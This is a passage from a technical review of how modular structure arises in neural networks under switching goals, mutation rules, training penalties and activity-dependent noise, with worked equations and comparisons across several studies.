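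Here $\bar w$ is the specialization of the matrices, which starts at 1, and $\bar c$ is the difference between the gates. The time constants are $\tau_c$ for the gates and $\tau_w$ for the weights, and a smaller constant means faster learning. Halfway through a switch the gates are equal, so $\bar c$ is 0. With $\tau_c = 0.03$ and $\tau_w = 1.3$, the values from one of the main simulations, specialization falls only to 0.994 before recovering. If the gates and weights learned at the same speed, it would fall to 0.71.

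Under some conditions, gradient descent can thus produce specialized parts from alternating tasks without a population of competing networks. Sandbrink and colleagues obtained similar specialization in an ordinary two-layer linear network without built-in gates, but only when they gave the second layer a faster learning rate and penalized its weights. They also added gates to a network already trained on handwritten digits, and alternated between the usual labels and a rearranged set. The gated network soon began to recover its accuracy quickly after each switch, while a comparison network had to keep relearning.

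Longer blocks increased specialization even when the total training time stayed the same. In the networks evolved in 2013, however, switching too slowly made MVG less effective. One possible explanation is that a closed gate protects an unused matrix during a long block, while the evolved networks had no such protection.

Kashtan and Alon's modules handled subtasks that both goals shared, while each matrix here held a whole task. After training on three tasks, the network could still combine its matrices to quickly learn new tasks that were sums of two of the old ones. But specialization gradually weakened as the tasks became more alike, and MVG uses goals that overlap by design.

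For the digit test, this mechanism could produce the wrong modules. Suppose the goal alternates between M1+M2 and M1−M2, which are uncorrelated and so resemble the unrelated tasks in these experiments. If each module specialized in one goal, one would compute the sum and the other the difference, so both would mix the digits.

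## Theory and fixed-task experiments on what produces modules

A model simple enough to solve by hand shows one way changing goals can produce modules. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Alon and two colleagues replaced the network with a single matrix $A$, which turns an input vector $v$ into the output $Av$. A goal is a short list of inputs, each with a desired output. Fitness falls with the squared distance between the actual and desired outputs, plus a small number $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the squared elements of $A$. A matrix counts as modular if its nonzero elements form blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

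### Two goals with one shared solution

Suppose a two-by-two matrix must turn (1,1) into (1,1). Its first row only has to satisfy $a_{11}+a_{12}=1$, and infinitely many rows do. If the penalty on a row is the sum of its squared entries, the row with the lowest penalty is (½, ½), at ½, compared with 1 for the modular row (1, 0). The same holds for the second row, so a fixed goal favors a matrix with ½ in every position, which is not modular at all.

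Now suppose the matrix must also turn (1,−1) into (1,−1). The first row then has to satisfy two equations:

$$a_{11}+a_{12}=1,\qquad a_{11}-a_{12}=1.$$

Only (1, 0) satisfies both. The second row must likewise be (0, 1), which leaves the identity matrix, and that is modular.

The model also explains why switching speeds up the search. Under the first goal alone, the matrix quickly reaches the line of solutions, then moves slowly along it towards the optimum. Errors away from the line shrink at a rate of $2(2+\varepsilon)$, and errors along it at only $2\varepsilon$, which is about 2,000 times slower when $\varepsilon=0.001$. When the goals alternate, moving along one goal's line means moving away from the other's, so no slow direction remains. If the goals stop changing, the matrix slowly returns to the non-modular optimum, much as the modular circuits of 2005 lost their modules under a fixed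 goal.

The two-by-two case is special because a diagonal matrix can solve any single pair of vectors that contain no zeros. The result also holds for larger matrices if all the goals share a modular solution. In a three-by-three example, the penalty was $5\varepsilon$ for the modular matrix and $3.7\varepsilon$ for the best matrix for one fixed goal, so the modular matrix was again favored only when the goals varied.

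Goals chosen at random usually have no solution in common, and switching between them kept the matrix near both solution sets without solving either goal. But some non-modular goals share a non-modular solution, and switching between those goals quickly led to it. In this model, switching therefore produces a modular solution only if the goals share one.

The matrix always moves in the direction in which fitness rises fastest, which amounts to gradient descent with a penalty on squared weights. The model therefore covers gradient-trained linear networks with no hidden layers. But in such a network, switching quickly between goals has the same effect as training on both at once. The vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) act as two training examples of a single function, so an ordinary shuffled dataset containing both would lead to the same matrix.

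The AND and OR goals of the retina task require opposite answers whenever exactly one side contains an object, so no fixed network can satisfy both, and a network trained on both at once could only compromise. The 2009 paper acknowledges that nonlinear systems cannot solve all their goals together the way the linear model can.

One variant of the model comes closer to the retina task. Its two goals had modular solutions that differed by 0.1 in one element. The matrix became modular and then moved back and forth between the two solutions, adapting almost perfectly if the switches were slow enough. Modular networks for AND and OR can also be close to each other, since they may differ only in one threshold. But the model does not show that modular solutions are the closest pair in a network with hidden layers. Non-modular pairs may be just as close, as with the sum-and-difference layer in the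 two-digit task. The 2009 result therefore makes it plausible that gradient descent would produce modules on the retina task, but does not predict that it will.

### Hidden layers and the form of mutations

Adding a hidden layer weakens the argument even when the goals agree completely. Friedlander and colleagues evolved two matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product had to equal a fixed goal matrix $G$. If $G$ is the identity, any invertible $A$ will do as long as $B$ is its inverse. For example,

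$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the left mixes the two channels, but together they keep the channels completely separate. The task determines what the network computes, but not how its hidden layer represents it.

In these simulations, whether populations became modular depended on the form of the mutations. Under a "sum rule", where a mutation adds a random number to a matrix element, populations solved the goal without becoming modular. Under a "product rule", where a mutation multiplies an element by a random number, typically close to 1, populations solved the goal equally well and both of their matrices became diagonal.

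The product rule produces modules because it changes each element in proportion to its size. An element that drifts close to zero changes very little, so it tends to stay there. For example, when two numbers only have to add up to 1, sum-rule populations spread along the whole line of solutions, while product-rule populations gather near (0, 1) and (1, 0). A symmetric version of the rule also produced modules, so the effect does not depend on mutations being more likely to shrink an element than to enlarge it.

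Modules evolved in these simulations with fixed goals and no penalty on connections, so neither changing goals nor a connection penalty is necessary. Very strict selection, however, trapped populations, because they often had to pass through less modular matrices to reach better ones.

Product-rule mutations made the matrices sparse, but the goal still determined whether they were also modular. A modular goal led to modules. When every output had to depend on every input, the product rule again created as many zeros as the goal allowed, six in total for a pair of three-by-three matrices, but this often left two triangular matrices, which do not divide into separate blocks.

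Friedlander and colleagues expected the product rule to widen the range of conditions in which MVG works, but they did not test the two together. They also argued that the rule describes biological mutations better, because the effects of successive mutations on the strength of a molecular interaction roughly multiply. Plain gradient descent does not keep weights near zero in the same way. The size of its step depends on how much a weight affects the error, so a weight at zero can still change by a large amount.

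### What gradient descent learns from a modular task

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, asked whether gradient descent finds a simple shared structure when the data also allow a more complicated solution. Each input in their datasets combined a set of reusable features, such as an object's size, shape and color, with an identifier unique to that example. The outputs had the same two parts. A network could compute the reusable outputs from the reusable features alone, which the paper calls a systematic mapping, or it could rely partly on the identifiers.

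The systematic mapping generalizes much better. Three two-valued features give eight possible examples. Learning the whole mapping requires all eight, but learning the reusable part requires only three linearly independent examples. Four random examples include three such examples 91% of the time.

Jarvis and colleagues nevertheless proved that a fully connected linear network with one hidden layer, trained from small random weights, does not learn the systematic mapping for any dataset in this family. The features and identifiers are correlated across the examples, so gradient descent learns from both. With three features and one identifier of size 1 per example, the trained network takes 8/9 of each reusable output from the features and 1/9 from the identifiers. Spreading an output over several correlated inputs keeps the weights small, and the same bias toward small weights put ½ in every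 position of the 2009 matrix.

The mapping became systematic only when one part of the network handled the reusable inputs and outputs and a completely separate part handled the identifiers. Splitting only the output side was not enough. A convolutional network showed a similar effect on images of three handwritten digits. It had to report each digit and classify the whole number into one of 1,000 categories. Sharing filters between the two tasks hurt its performance on new images, while a network with separate filters for each task reported the individual digits almost perfectly.

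These results concern only fixed tasks, and the researchers specified the successful divisions by hand. The results don't show whether a family of related tasks could provide the missing information.

### What a family of tasks can reveal

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* with a "teacher" network that contains several modules, each a set of weights. For each task, the teacher adds a few of these modules together in some proportion. A "student" network with the same design is given only the teacher's inputs and outputs, and must infer the modules and their proportions in each task.

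The student can recover the modules under three main conditions:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The tasks form a connected chain, in which no group of modules appears only apart from the rest.
- The student has no more modules or hidden units than the teacher.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has trained on every module, but it may fail on a task that combines 1 with 6, because it could have arranged its hidden units differently for modules 1–3 and modules 4–6. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 fixes this. A student that then fits the training tasks perfectly can solve every other combination, and the number of tasks it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

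The third condition matters because a student with spare modules can use a separate one for each task and never learn what the tasks share. This is a real risk for MVG with only two goals. In practice, a slightly oversized student learned better, but recovery became noticeably worse when the tasks used discrete combinations and the student had more than twice as many modules as the teacher, or more than eight times as many hidden units.

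The theorem also applies to a student whose design already includes modules, and two common designs without them failed on new combinations in the experiments. Schug and colleagues could not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the modular solution. Even when the student does recover the teacher's modules, it does so only up to a linear transformation, so each of its modules may be a blend of several of the teacher's. For example, a student whose modules were the sum and the difference of two teacher modules could still solve every task.

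Sandbrink and colleagues saw a related kind of reuse in their gated networks. When each row of a weight matrix had its own gate, the networks quickly learned new tasks assembled from rows of old ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) addresses the recovery problem for language models. It gives sufficient conditions for training data to determine separate reasoning skills and how they connect, up to relabeling, which would rule out blends of skills.

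### Activity costs and the range of the data

If the tasks allow both blended and separate representations, a training penalty can determine which one a network learns. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when using separate neurons gives the lower penalty. Their linear network must represent several factors, such as an object's identity and position, so that they can be reconstructed exactly. Neurons' activity cannot be negative, and training minimizes their squared activity plus the squared weights. A network counts as modular if each neuron responds to at most one factor.

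Earlier theory had shown that modules form when the factors are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that every combination of the factors' extreme values occurs in the data. This condition matters because each neuron needs a constant term large enough to keep its activity from going negative. Suppose two factors each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons need constants of 1 each, whose squares sum to 2. A neuron that holds the sum of the factors needs a constant of 2 if both can be −1 at once, and its square is 4. If they are never both −1 and the sum never falls below −1, a constant of 1 is enough. Its square is 1, less than the total for two separate neurons, which favors mixing.

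The exact condition also takes correlations into account. With each factor $s_j$ shifted to have a mean of zero, and its sign chosen so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum, the best network is modular if and only if

$$\left(\min_i w^\top s^{(i)}\right)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\langle s_js_k\rangle>\sum_j\left(w_j\min_i s_j^{(i)}\right)^2$$

for every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more factors. Here $i$ runs over the examples and the angle brackets denote an average.

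Two ranges show how the test works:

- **A full square.** If two uncorrelated factors range from −1 to 1 and all four corners occur, the left side is $w_1^2+w_2^2+2|w_1w_2|$ and the right side is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The condition holds. A correlation adds $2w_1w_2\langle s_1s_2\rangle$ to the left side, but this cannot cancel the extra term, because the average product stays strictly between −1 and 1 when all four corners occur.
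- **A diagonal line.** If the factors are always equal and spread evenly from −1 to 1, take $w=(1,-1)$. The weighted sum is always 0 and the average product is 1/3, so the left side is −2/3 and the right side is 2. The condition fails, and the best network mixes the factors.

The diagonal is an extreme case because its two factors are really a single factor. But the same weights also break the condition for a wider band, where the factors differ by at most 0.5.

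Experiments with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one, the network had to output which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where the pixel was within that region. Removing combinations of extreme values from the data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left those combinations in place. Without the non-negativity constraint and the penalties, the network did not form modules even when the two factors were independent. The theory assumes perfect reconstruction, but when a network could trade some accuracy for lower penalties, it ignored very rare combinations. Combinations of extreme values therefore affect modularity only if they occur often enough.

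### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete found another way to penalise mixing. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, they trained networks with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units each. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of a single input, so the ideal network would have four separate channels. The inputs varied independently, so all combinations of extreme values were possible.

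They added random noise to each hidden unit, with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the unit's activity. No modules appeared without noise, or with additive noise, which has the same variance at every level of activity ($\alpha=0$). Four clear groups appeared when the variance grew in proportion to the activity ($\alpha=1$) or its square ($\alpha=2$). The researchers used the weights to identify groups of units in a layer that received similar inputs.

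For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2|h_j|^\alpha,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $i$. With additive noise, the activity drops out and only the sum of squared weights remains, which is the ordinary weight penalty.

Mixing does not increase that penalty. If two hidden units each feed one output with a weight of 1, the squared weights sum to 2. If the units instead carry the sum and the difference of the two signals, each divided by √2, then each output needs both units, with weights of ±1/√2, and the four squared weights again sum to 2. The sum of the squared incoming weights is also unchanged, so the penalty does not push gradient descent toward separate channels.

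Even noise whose variance grew with the square of the activity failed to produce modules in a linear network that had to copy its four inputs. A plausible explanation is that linear units can go negative, so the sum and difference need no extra constant to stay above zero and have the same total squared activity as the original signals. This would also explain why the leaky ReLU units in the main experiment, which pass on only a tenth of any negative value, behaved differently. But noise with $\alpha=1$ did produce modules in a linear network when only one input was nonzero in each example. Mixing increases the noise in that case, because a signal of 1 becomes two activities of 1/√2, which add up to about 1.4.

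The researchers then removed the noise and used the formula as a penalty, summed over all layers. Modules appeared again, though less clearly with tanh or sigmoid units, whose output levels off at high inputs. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules but left some units permanently inactive. Dropout produced modules too, since randomly switching off a unit causes a larger disturbance when the unit is more active. Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate.

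The penalty also worked on tasks that required some mixing. When the task required combining two of the four signals at the end, the network kept all four separate until its last layer. When the task required combining two inputs at the start, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept the channels separate after that.

All of this takes a great deal of data. To learn that an output does not depend on a certain input, the network needs nearby examples that differ in that input, and nearby examples become rare as the number of inputs grows. Qian and colleagues estimated that the number of examples required is roughly

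$$N\approx\beta D\left(\frac{L}{\Delta}\right)^D,$$

where $D$ is the number of independent inputs, $L$ is the range of each input, $\Delta$ is how close the examples must be, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\Delta$ is a tenth of the range, each additional input multiplies the requirement by more than ten. Their simulations also showed exponential growth. The penalty leads to modules only once the data have revealed that the task is modular.

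### What the task leaves for a cost to decide

The two-digit task shows how a changing goal and an activity cost could each help produce modules. In this example, the last hidden layer has two units whose activities cannot go below zero, and every pair of digits from 0 to 9 is equally likely. The table gives the average sum of the two units' squared activities.

| Goal | What the two units hold | Squared activity |
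|---|---|---|
| Always M1+M2 | M1 and M2 | 57 |
| Always M1+M2 | (M1+M2)/2 in both | 48.75 |
| a×M1 + b×M2, with a and b changing | M1 and M2 | 57 |
| a×M1 + b×M2, with a and b changing | (M1+M2)/√2 and (M1−M2+9)/√2 | 97.5 |

Under the fixed goal, both options use output weights of 1 and 1, so an activity penalty favors mixing the digits. Under the changing goal, the layer cannot keep only the sum. The two remaining options have equal squared weights, but the mixed one needs a constant of 9 to keep the difference from going negative, and it has much higher activity. Separating the digits here therefore requires both the changing goal, which makes the network keep both digits, and the activity penalty, which favors keeping them separate. This calculation covers only one layer, and gradient descent might still fail to find the lower-activity solution.

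In the retina task, by contrast, alternating between AND and OR does not by itself require a separate signal for each side. A last hidden layer with one unit for AND and one for OR could serve both goals, with the output switching between them, and each unit would mix the left and right sides. In 2005, the limits on connections and size were not enough on their own to separate the two sides, so the separation that Kashtan and Alon observed may have needed both the switching and the limits.
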